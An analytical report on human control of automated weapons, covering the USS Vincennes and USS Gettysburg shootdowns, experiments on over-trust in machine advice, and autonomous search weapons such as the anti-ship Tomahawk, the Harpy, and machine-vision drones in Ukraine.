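The American task force in the Gulf had directed ships to treat all tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", a rule that mattered more than any in the software. Flight 655 received that label as it crossed the coast. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later ordered a correction to the task force's directives.

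### What the crew could see

The captain and his senior officers sat in a dark room facing four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track as a symbol on a map, with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show live altitude, so somebody had to select the aircraft on an individual console and read the number from a small text display that also listed about ten other items.

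Altitude matters because an aircraft climbing steadily is less likely to be attacking. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. To judge whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, someone had to read its displayed altitude, remember it and read it again later. Captain Will Rogers did not usually do this himself because he thought trained operators read the consoles better than he did.

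The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a less obvious fault. Only military aircraft normally reply to its challenges in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. An operator on the *Vincennes* could challenge an aircraft from a separate control box, which accepted replies only from within its own range gate. When the operator selected a moving aircraft, the gate did not follow it unless he moved the gate by hand. He could therefore have an airliner selected on his console while the box was still receiving replies from the airfield the airliner had left.

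The map on the large screen also misrepresented the airliner's route. It showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, slightly west of the true centre. Flight 655 was 3.37 miles from the centre and well inside the airway. Rogers treated its position as evidence that it was not an airliner, because in his experience airliners kept to the centreline.

### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* and a frigate, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 Greenwich time. The *Vincennes* crossed into Iranian territorial waters during this fight. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The cruiser's radar detected the airliner 47 miles away, at 900 feet, and the system gave it the track number 4474.

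Another frigate, USS *Sides*, had detected the same aircraft and reported it over the ships' data link as 4131. The computer on the *Vincennes* matched the two tracks to one aircraft and replaced the number 4474 with 4131. About three minutes later a British ship, HMS *Manchester*, reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east under the number 4474.

Some later accounts blame the change of number, since anyone who asked for 4474 after that would have received another aircraft's data. Fogarty's analysts found that two aircraft never shared a number on the link, and they ruled out a mix-up of tracks by the system. But the tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to the distant aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, when it was about 380. A person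 confusing the two tracks may therefore have introduced the false speed. This explains the false altitude poorly, because the distant aircraft was above 11,000 feet and the crew remembered 7,800.

The crew considered that the aircraft might be civilian. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline timetable, and the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

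At 06:50 the identification operator reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 never sent that code. The operator had kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the range gate, which was still over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals much further than normal, and Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Within a minute of the report, another operator had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen.

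About a minute later an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but when it reached 20 miles he waited. His ship had been sending radio warnings on military and international distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the airline's pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency, and that the wording of the warnings left it unclear which aircraft they were for.

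The altitude reports Rogers received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer responsible for track information began wrongly reporting that it was descending, and repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free. Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

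| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760, throughout | Mode II, 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Rising steadily to 13,500 feet | Falling in the last half-minute |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | Increasing; later recalled as 445 to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

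### Display faults, stress and command decisions

The false F-14 report is the clearest example of a display fault. The control box showed a reply from one aircraft beside the selection of another, and an operator had to remember where the gate was to know that the two did not match. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected track. He also recommended a review of operator training, because a well-drilled operator could have moved the gate by hand.

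The displays are much harder to blame for the altitude reports. The petty officer's console showed the altitude rising while he announced that it was falling. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for altitude, or that he might have confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical staff proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which he became convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from him.

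Their memories changed too. Several men recalled that the aircraft was between 6,000 and 8,000 feet when the missiles left the ship, but it was at almost 13,000. One said he had not been able to get the figure 7,800 out of his mind, an altitude the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

Conditions in the room made such mistakes more likely. The ship's forward gun had jammed, so the *Vincennes* turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and equipment fell from the desks. The screens flickered. So many people had joined the voice circuit meant for senior officers that it degraded, and its users had to keep switching to another circuit.

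Rogers's arrangements had removed a check on the reports. He had moved the main responsibility for the air picture from its usual post to a trusted officer beside him, who also had to talk to higher command by radio. A less experienced officer took the usual post. The trusted officer passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named him as Commander Lustig and said the Pentagon faulted him for failing to verify what he told the captain.

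Showing altitude on the large screen might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and wanted crucial information separated from the rest. But he doubted that the false altitude had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, this one was heading for the ship and did not answer, and the captain had very little time. Crist, however, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

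Crist's view seems more persuasive. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles, so the evidence had not been enough for him then, and the alleged dive was the most alarming thing he heard in the minute before he fired. If a shared screen had shown the altitude rising, others in the room could have contradicted the petty officer who reported the dive. That might not have prevented the shootdown, since two men had the correct altitude in front of them and failed to use it.

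The *Sides* provides a rough comparison. Two of her crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight, and her captain judged it no threat after considering its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from it and how earlier flights had behaved. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards her, so one cannot attribute the difference to better judgment alone.

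Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the system's own data. Rogers relied on people who had trusted one misleading reply from a machine and then stopped checking the others. Over-reliance on a machine therefore only partly explains his decision to fire.

The firing procedure required several people to act, but this gave no protection against a mistake they all shared. Before a launch, one operator had to request a radar beam to guide the missile, the air-defence officer had to assign a weapon, the captain had to turn his key, and the first operator had to authorise firing. The officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. The operator pressed the request button more than 20 times before the system accepted it. These problems delayed the attack a little, but everyone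 involved in these steps believed the target was an F-14.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, lists six dimensions of human control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Rogers had the first two in full, since nothing could fire without him. But he had under four minutes from learning of the aircraft to deciding, most of which he spent on the gunboats, and he misunderstood the situation.

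### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The cruiser was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, whose aircraft had just carried out their first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As the carrier's fighters returned to land, the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for cruise missiles, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation. The crew fired at both and hit one. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The incident caused no deaths or major injuries.

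This time the equipment had failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found important systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had "noticeably degraded" and regularly dropped out. The IFF equipment had also broken down several times, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also cites limits of the cruiser's own radar and radar trouble on the E-2D, the carrier's early-warning aircraft.

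A change of watch turned these faults into a false picture. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators took over in the cruiser's combat information centre while the fighters were returning, and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The fighters appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. A missing IFF reply is suspicious if the system is working but is no evidence of anything if the ship's own equipment is broken, and the operator sees the same "unknown" label in both cases. Apparently, nothing prompted the men who fired to ask which case it was. In Boardman and McNeish's terms, they lacked an understanding of the system, whereas Rogers's crew had misunderstood the situation.

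The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident mainly to human and organizational failures rather than equipment or displays. It names too few opportunities for the cruiser and the carrier group to train together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who doubted a decision did not speak up strongly enough. Investigators also found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognized the aircraft as friendly. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the incident preventable.

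These findings partly support the Navy's case. Before the engagement, commanders could have repaired the IFF, briefed the new watch or restricted firing while aircraft were landing. Once it began, somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the crew could still hold fire, as they did with the third aircraft. But a colleague looking at the same "unknown" label could have provided useful backup only by remembering the fault too.

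The *Gettysburg* was also under greater pressure than the *Vincennes* in one respect, because crews in the Red Sea faced real cruise missiles, which arrive much faster than an airliner. An operator who waited to be certain about each contact might have lost the ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* notes that the Houthi volley came earlier than the crew had expected, only hours after the American strikes.

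### Experiments on machine advice

Accidents show what went wrong in particular crews, but not how often people would have made the same mistake with a different display. Experiments can estimate this better, usually by giving many people the same task and controlling what the machine displays.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave worthless advice to volunteers playing the operator of an armed drone. The team first showed the volunteers pictures of civilian victims of drone strikes and urged them to treat the task as real. The volunteers then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each for less than a second, with symbols that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image came back without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and how confident they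 were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment used more than 130 students, some with a physical robot in the room and others with one on a screen. The second recruited more than 400 people online and varied how human the robot looked. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment in a little under 60 per cent of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their initial judgments were right about 70 per cent of the time, but the robot's random advice reduced this to nearer 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and the most human-looking robot had slightly more influence than the least human-looking one.

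A volunteer who half remembered an image and thought the robot had a better view of it had good reason to change their mind when it disagreed. But if a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a perfect adviser would disagree with them in only 30 per cent of cases, and the robot disagreed in about half. Attentive volunteers could therefore have begun to distrust it after enough rounds, though they got no feedback that would have made this easy.

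Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a much larger and more varied group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, in samples meant to represent the populations of nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent.

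People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how favourably the adviser was described also affected how people used the advice. This suggests that a short introductory course could make military operators more trusting of AI than no course at all. The study cannot establish that, however, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

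### From volunteers to crews

Neither experiment used missile crews. Students who had just learned the task had no professional standards, no colleagues to consult and no experience of the machine's past errors, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They might therefore have deferred to the machine more quickly than trained operators would. But they were also rested and, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, were not fighting gunboats at the same time, which might have made them less likely to defer.

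Research on pilots suggests that professional training does not reliably prevent such errors. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automated systems sometimes failed. One message warned of an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. The pilots shut the engine down, although they later said that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. About two-thirds of them also remembered at least one supporting sign that was never there. The men on the *Vincennes* who remembered a diving aircraft made a similar mistake.

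The laboratory results are better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of its frequency. They suggest that a confident message on a screen can outweigh a person's own correct judgment, and that experience reduces this effect less than one would hope. They do not show that a trained crew would obey bad advice two times out of three.

### Remedies and their cost in time

Designers have tried three main ways to make people think before they accept a machine's answer: showing how uncertain the answer is, delaying it, and asking for the person's own judgment first. Most of the experiments come from aviation, medicine and everyday tasks.

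Showing uncertainty has helped some professionals. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Some pilots also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence, which took only a glance to read. They stalled less often than the others and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. But Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores can improve people's sense of when to trust an AI without making the joint decisions more accurate. A low score warns people that the AI may be wrong, but it does not give them the right answer if they have no information that the AI lacks.

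A small study of combat identification by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) comes closest to the problem on the *Gettysburg*. Their aid recognised friendly soldiers by an electronic reply and labelled everyone else "unknown". People used the label more sensibly when the experimenters told them how reliable it was. An air-defence display could give operators similar information by showing how often friendly aircraft were failing to reply that day.

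Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to improve the nutrition of meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One version made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another gave it only on request, and a third had them decide before seeing it and then let them change their answer. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing its advice and an explanation. They did not eliminate it, and people tended to dislike the versions that helped them most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, so an armed force could not count on the benefit for every operator.

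A thirty-second wait matters far more in air defense than in choosing lunch. Flight 655 was covering more than six nautical miles a minute, so it would have come over three nautical miles closer during the wait. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado had about one minute and would have lost half of it. Against a fast missile, a forced wait could take up the whole engagement.

Making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice need not take longer, at least for specialists who are already examining the evidence. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw an AI's reading of an X-ray at the start, while others had to record a provisional view before seeing it. The second group took no more time, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less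 likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. On a warship, the same tendency could lead an operator to ignore a correct warning of an incoming missile.

The order of information also matters when the advice comes from a person. Once the large screen on the *Vincennes* showed the label "F-14", nobody in the room could assess the aircraft without knowing what a colleague thought it was. A second operator, working at the same time as the first, could have judged its altitude, speed and code before seeing the label, so the check need not have delayed the captain. It would have required another trained person and a console that hid the first operator's conclusion, both in place before the aircraft took off.

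Several of the most useful changes would take no time from the crew. An altitude trend on the shared screen, a range gate that follows its target and a visible warning that the ship's own IFF is broken all remove work that operators otherwise have to do under fire. The Pentagon directive quoted by CNAS (2023) already requires something close to the IFF warning, since operators' displays must give "transparent feedback on system status".

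## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the Harpy: searching for a target without a human link

The American Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the Israeli Harpy, two weapons with Cold War origins, each flew to an area, searched it and attacked whatever matched their target profile. Nobody could contact them in flight, so their crews had to make every decision before launch, about a place the weapon would reach half an hour or even several hours later. By contrast, the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* could hold their fire until the last moment, and a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

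### A missile sent to find a ship

The US Navy put the anti-ship Tomahawk on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a 2016 article in the U.S. Naval Institute magazine *Naval History*. The missile carried a 1,000-pound warhead and could fly about 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres), far beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy first and report its position.

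From that report the crew worked out a bearing and an estimated distance. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, a missile that detected no target at the end of its outward flight began a search pattern meant to cover everywhere the ship could have gone at top speed since launch. A technical reference page, *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, describes the pattern as serpentine. A passive receiver picked up enemy radar transmissions, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship once it detected one.

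During development, engineers fixed the seeker and its rules for locking on, taking much of the design from the Harpoon, a shorter-range missile. The crew set the direction and distance of the search and decided whether to fire. After launch, they could not update or recall the missile.

CNAS counts the Tomahawk anti-ship missile as autonomous, which seems right because the crew's intention could not affect the choice of target once the search had begun. Under the Geneva chair's test, the crew might seem to have chosen the target themselves, since they usually had a particular ship in mind. But the missile could not recognise that ship. It had only a class of target, roughly anything at sea that returned a ship-sized echo, and selected a member of that class by itself.

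### How many other ships are in the circle

The missile flew at Mach 0.75, roughly 500 knots at low altitude, so it needed about half an hour to cover its full range. A warship moving at 30 knots travels 15 nautical miles, or 27.8 kilometres, in that time. Since it may have gone in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle with that radius:

π × (27.8 km)² ≈ 2,400 square kilometres

Suppose, for illustration, that these waters hold one other vessel per 500 square kilometres. The circle would then contain about five vessels besides the target. If the missile attacked the first vessel it met, and was equally likely to meet any of the six first, it would hit the target one time in six.

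The number of bystanders that could draw an attack depends on four things:

bystanders at risk = vessels per km² × π × (target's speed × time)² × share of vessels that match the profile

| Minutes since the last sighting | Search radius (km) | Area (km²) | Other vessels in the area | At risk if one in five matches the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 270 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 1,080 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
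| 30 | 27.8 | 2,420 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 55.6 | 9,700 | 19.4 | 3.9 |

Time matters most because the search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, not since launch. If the patrol aircraft's report is already half an hour old when the crew fires, and the missile flies for another half hour, the area is four times as large as it would be with a fresh report. A helicopter that stayed near the target could keep the report fresh until launch, but after that the crew had no way to send the missile what the helicopter saw.

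A crew could instead search a smaller circle. Halving the radius in the half-hour case leaves about one other vessel inside. But if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the full circle, the smaller circle has only a one-in-four chance of containing it. A narrower search therefore reduces the risk to other ships mainly because the missile finds fewer ships of any kind, including the target.

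Of these changes, only a better target profile protects bystanders without shrinking the search. If four of the five other vessels are fishing boats, a seeker that rejects small boats leaves one at risk. If the seeker accepts only ships that transmit with a particular naval radar, it puts almost no bystanders at risk, but it also misses a warship that has switched its radar off.

Missile designers have also tried to solve the search problem by using many missiles at once. CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs organisation, argues that analysts should compare the circle with the area that a whole salvo can sweep, and that a warship has almost no way to escape seekers flying side by side. Searching with a salvo makes the target easier to find, but it also brings every other vessel in the circle within view of a seeker, so the salvo depends even more on a good target profile.

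### Why the US Navy withdrew it

The Navy removed the missile from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS's *Tomahawk*. It had never used one in combat.

GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) gives the closest thing to an official reason from the time for the missile's withdrawal. Navy officials told the auditors, who did their work in 1992 and 1993, that the missile's mission had shrunk because it was "not particularly suited" to coastal waters that might be crowded with combatant and noncombatant ships. The Navy had originally intended it for use against ships in a battle group on the open ocean, and its seeker had not changed to suit more crowded waters. The officials were explaining the reduced mission, and the GAO does not record the decision to withdraw the missile altogether.

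Doubts about targeting arose before the missile entered service. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, published in February 1981, cited the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises held in 1978. The evaluation showed that the fleet's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited, and that identification was especially weak. GAO added that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile and that the threat was relatively low. The Navy bought it anyway, so these weaknesses alone cannot explain why it gave the missile up 13 years after the report.

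Paul Scharre's *Army of None* gave a fuller explanation much later, in an interview with Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the missile in the 1980s. McGrath said that crews were not confident about how the situation would change between launch and arrival. The missile could not reliably tell an enemy ship from a merchant vessel in its path. That risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but permission to fire was unlikely in anything less, and McGrath called the missile "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also disliked the idea of wasting an expensive missile on an empty patch of sea. The GAO's 1981 figures put the programme's cost at $4.4 million a missile, about five times that of a Harpoon.

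McGrath's account is good evidence of how a trained user saw the weapon, but weaker evidence of what Navy leaders were thinking in 1994. The *Naval History* article gives similar reasons: the fleet could not then identify ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way while the subsonic missile was in flight.

In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, Dmitry Filipoff calls the arguments for withdrawing the missile "ill-conceived". He writes that the Navy could aim the Tomahawk at targets far beyond the Harpoon's range, and that NATO might have had to fight in the crowded Mediterranean and Baltic anyway. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the missile was useless, but it assumes a war in which commanders would accept the loss of some merchant ships. In a smaller conflict off a busy coast, sinking one neutral tanker could do more damage than letting a warship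 escape.

Filipoff also points out that the Navy converted its anti-ship Tomahawks into land-attack missiles, but this was probably not its main reason for withdrawing them. After the Kosovo war of 1999, Lewis reported in *Flight International* that the Navy still had 500 deactivated anti-ship Tomahawks and would convert 200. The Navy would hardly have kept so many in storage for five years if it had withdrawn them mainly to reuse them.

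The officers objected because they did not trust the missile to find the right ship. None of these accounts gives autonomy itself, or the law of war, as the Navy's reason.

### The Harpy and its library of radars

The Harpy, a 135-kilogram drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), carries a warhead and attacks air-defence radars on land. A battery of three trucks can launch up to 54 of these drones. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an undated trade-press account, describes how the Harpy works.

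The crew plans the Harpy's mission at a ground station and loads each drone's program before launch, including the waypoints that define its patrol area. They also test the seeker against a radar simulator. The drone flies to its area and can stay there for several hours. When its seeker picks up a suspicious radar, the software compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically towards the source and explodes just above it. If the radar goes silent first, the drone can break off and resume its search. If it has found nothing by the end of the mission, it destroys itself over a designated area.

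Once the Harpy is in the air, the side that launched it can no longer intervene, but the enemy's radar crew can still stop the attack by switching off their radar. That often suits the attacker, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles at aircraft. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile for the same kind of target. HARM has only a short time in flight to find a radar that people have directed it towards, while the Harpy can also search for sites that nobody knew about. IAI still advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous and independent" in its latest brochure, *HARPY* (2025).

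A radar signal makes a much better target profile than a ship's echo. Radars differ in frequency, pulse length, pulse spacing and how their beams sweep the sky, so a library entry can describe a particular type quite closely. A bus or a farm building emits no such signal, so it will not match.

But the seeker detects only the radar's signal, which carries no information about what is nearby. A radar in a school playground produces the same match as an identical one in an empty field. A camera, by contrast, collects light from everything in view. The signal also cannot show who is operating the radar, which matters if both sides own the same model. Defense Update notes that the Harpy explodes above its target to do the most damage to the antenna "and surrounding facilities", which its seeker cannot detect.

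Only the commander can weigh the Harpy's expected harm to civilians, and only before launch. The commander may know what is near every radar in the area at launch, but two hours later a truck-mounted radar may have moved from a field to a street lined with flats.

### The Harop and the operator's link

IAI's later Harop, also known as the Harpy 2, has a camera and a communications link. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes its guidance as "man-in-the-loop", and *Army of None* says the operator can aim it directly at a target. A person can therefore look at the radar and whatever is next to it before the attack.

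Designers probably had another reason besides human control for adding a camera. A radar crew can protect itself from a Harpy by switching off its radar. Defense Update reported that the systems offered to succeed the Harpy would identify targets visually, so they could attack radars even after they stopped transmitting.

Even when a weapon has a human link, its operator may not use it. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted the Harop among 49 deployed systems that could detect possible targets and attack them without human intervention, according to an *Economist* article that Scharre (2019) republished in part. The smaller Mini Harpy has both kinds of seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of targets whether or not they transmit. To attack targets that don't transmit, a weapon acting by itself needs another way to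 recognize them, such as the learned image recognition that drones in Ukraine use. Still, Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many current loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval for each strike. The campaign group attributes this to uncertainty about when and where the munitions would otherwise attack in land areas with many civilians.

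A data link would have reduced the area that a missile like the anti-ship Tomahawk had to search. If an aircraft still watching the target had sent an updated position ten minutes before the missile arrived, the search circle would have shrunk from 2,400 square kilometres to 270, and the expected number of other vessels in it from about five to one half. When Scharre asked McGrath which feature he would most want in a future weapon, McGrath said "You've got to talk to the missile" and chose a data link over autonomy.

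The land-attack Tomahawk gained a satellite link in 2004. According to *Tomahawk*, a page by the Navy's aviation command, the link lets commanders send the missile to any of 15 alternative targets or to new coordinates during flight. Commanders can also use the missile's sensors to see whether an earlier missile has destroyed the target, and divert it if so. When the Navy revived the idea of an anti-ship version in 2012, its plan included a radio, according to *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV*.

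Links to a human operator also have drawbacks. An enemy can jam them, and *Army of None* notes that jam-resistant methods have limited range and bandwidth, which makes video particularly hard to send. A weapon that transmits pictures reveals itself to anyone with a suitable receiver, much as a radar reveals itself to a Harpy. People take time to decide, too. While an operator studied an image for 30 seconds, a Tomahawk would fly nearly eight kilometres, and a radar crew might pack up and leave.

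An enemy with a jammer can also exploit whatever the weapon is designed to do when it loses its link. Jamming removes the operator from the decision if the weapon keeps searching and attacks by itself, and protects the target if the weapon goes home or destroys itself. Designers can compromise by letting the missile continue only towards a target that people have already chosen. Lockheed Martin says its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can find a "predefined target" among many ships when the enemy is interfering with communications. This works only if the missile's sensors can distinguish one ship from another, which the old Tomahawk's could not.

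### Limits of time and area, and self-destruct functions

A commander who cannot call a weapon back can still restrict where it searches and for how long. According to CNAS, the United States has limited its autonomous weapons to particular classes of target and to set search areas and times. The ICRC's proposals for international rules include similar limits.

The effect of such limits depends on where the weapon is used. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It could wait for a long time and reach targets 8,000 yards away, but CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the water, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

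On land, a very short search can serve the same purpose. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, scatters 40 small munitions that detect and attack vehicles by themselves. Each has only a few seconds to find a target, so the person who drops the bomb must already know that tanks are there. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that fighter pilots who fire at aircraft beyond visual range have meaningful control, even though they depend entirely on sensors and computers, because what they know when they fire is likely to be true when the missile arrives.

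Designers of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, tried to give a weapon more freedom within firm limits. It was a small American munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, which had been hard to catch in the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and attack anything that matched its target library. If the search area was closer, it had fuel to cover more ground. LOCAAS passed its tests but was never fielded. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

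The limits also fail in ways that no commander can correct from the ground. Inside the box, a weapon does not distinguish between matches, even if one has become unlawful to attack since launch. The boundary is only as accurate as the weapon's navigation. CSIS reports that about ten land-attack Tomahawks drifted off course early in the 2003 Iraq war and crashed in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Those missiles had fixed targets, but a weapon that searched for its own could have attacked one in the wrong country.

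Self-destruct functions are meant for armed weapons that have found no target and are running out of fuel. A Harpy that destroys itself over an empty area leaves no live warhead on the ground, but the mechanism has to work and the area has to still be empty hours after the crew chose it. Neither IAI nor Defense Update gives a failure rate.

Destroying an unused weapon is also expensive, which may help explain why such weapons are rare. CNAS (2014) pointed out that the Harpy's technology was decades old and fairly simple, and asked why states had not built more weapons like it. Scharre later answered in *Army of None* that commanders gain little from launching without a known target if they lose the weapon whenever the search fails. He expects long searches to be more attractive with drones that can land with their missiles unused.

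## Drones that recognise targets by machine vision in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine use machine vision, which means that an onboard computer analyses pictures from a camera. They can therefore attack lorries, trenches and soldiers, whereas the Harpy can find only targets that transmit. Russian and Ukrainian engineers added machine vision mainly because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones shortly before impact. Most of this software follows an object that a pilot has chosen. By late 2026, however, Ukraine had tested a drone that chose objects by itself, and there was good but incomplete evidence that Russia was using such drones in attacks.

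### How jamming created the requirement

One of the most common attack drones in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its nose and crashes into the target. The pilot needs the video and the command signal until impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, and cover wider areas with larger ones. It adds that Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and that even without jamming, a drone that drops behind a hill may lose its signal and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres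 in that time.

Portable jammers block control over a fairly short distance, so software has to fly the drone only briefly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which is how long the software must fly it if the pilot can hand over control just outside the jammed area.

Jamming also hampered the Skydio X2, an American drone built to outdated requirements. Skydio told CSIS that it had designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the armed forces had places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The drone therefore used fixed frequencies, and its crews could not escape a jammer by changing channel. In Ukraine it lost communications and range, and Skydio lost its good reputation with Ukrainian forces. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D,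 which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. This is Skydio's own account, in which it also claims to have warned of the problem. The X2 failed because of its radio design rather than target recognition, but the failure, like Patriot's clock error, originated in a requirement written for a different war.

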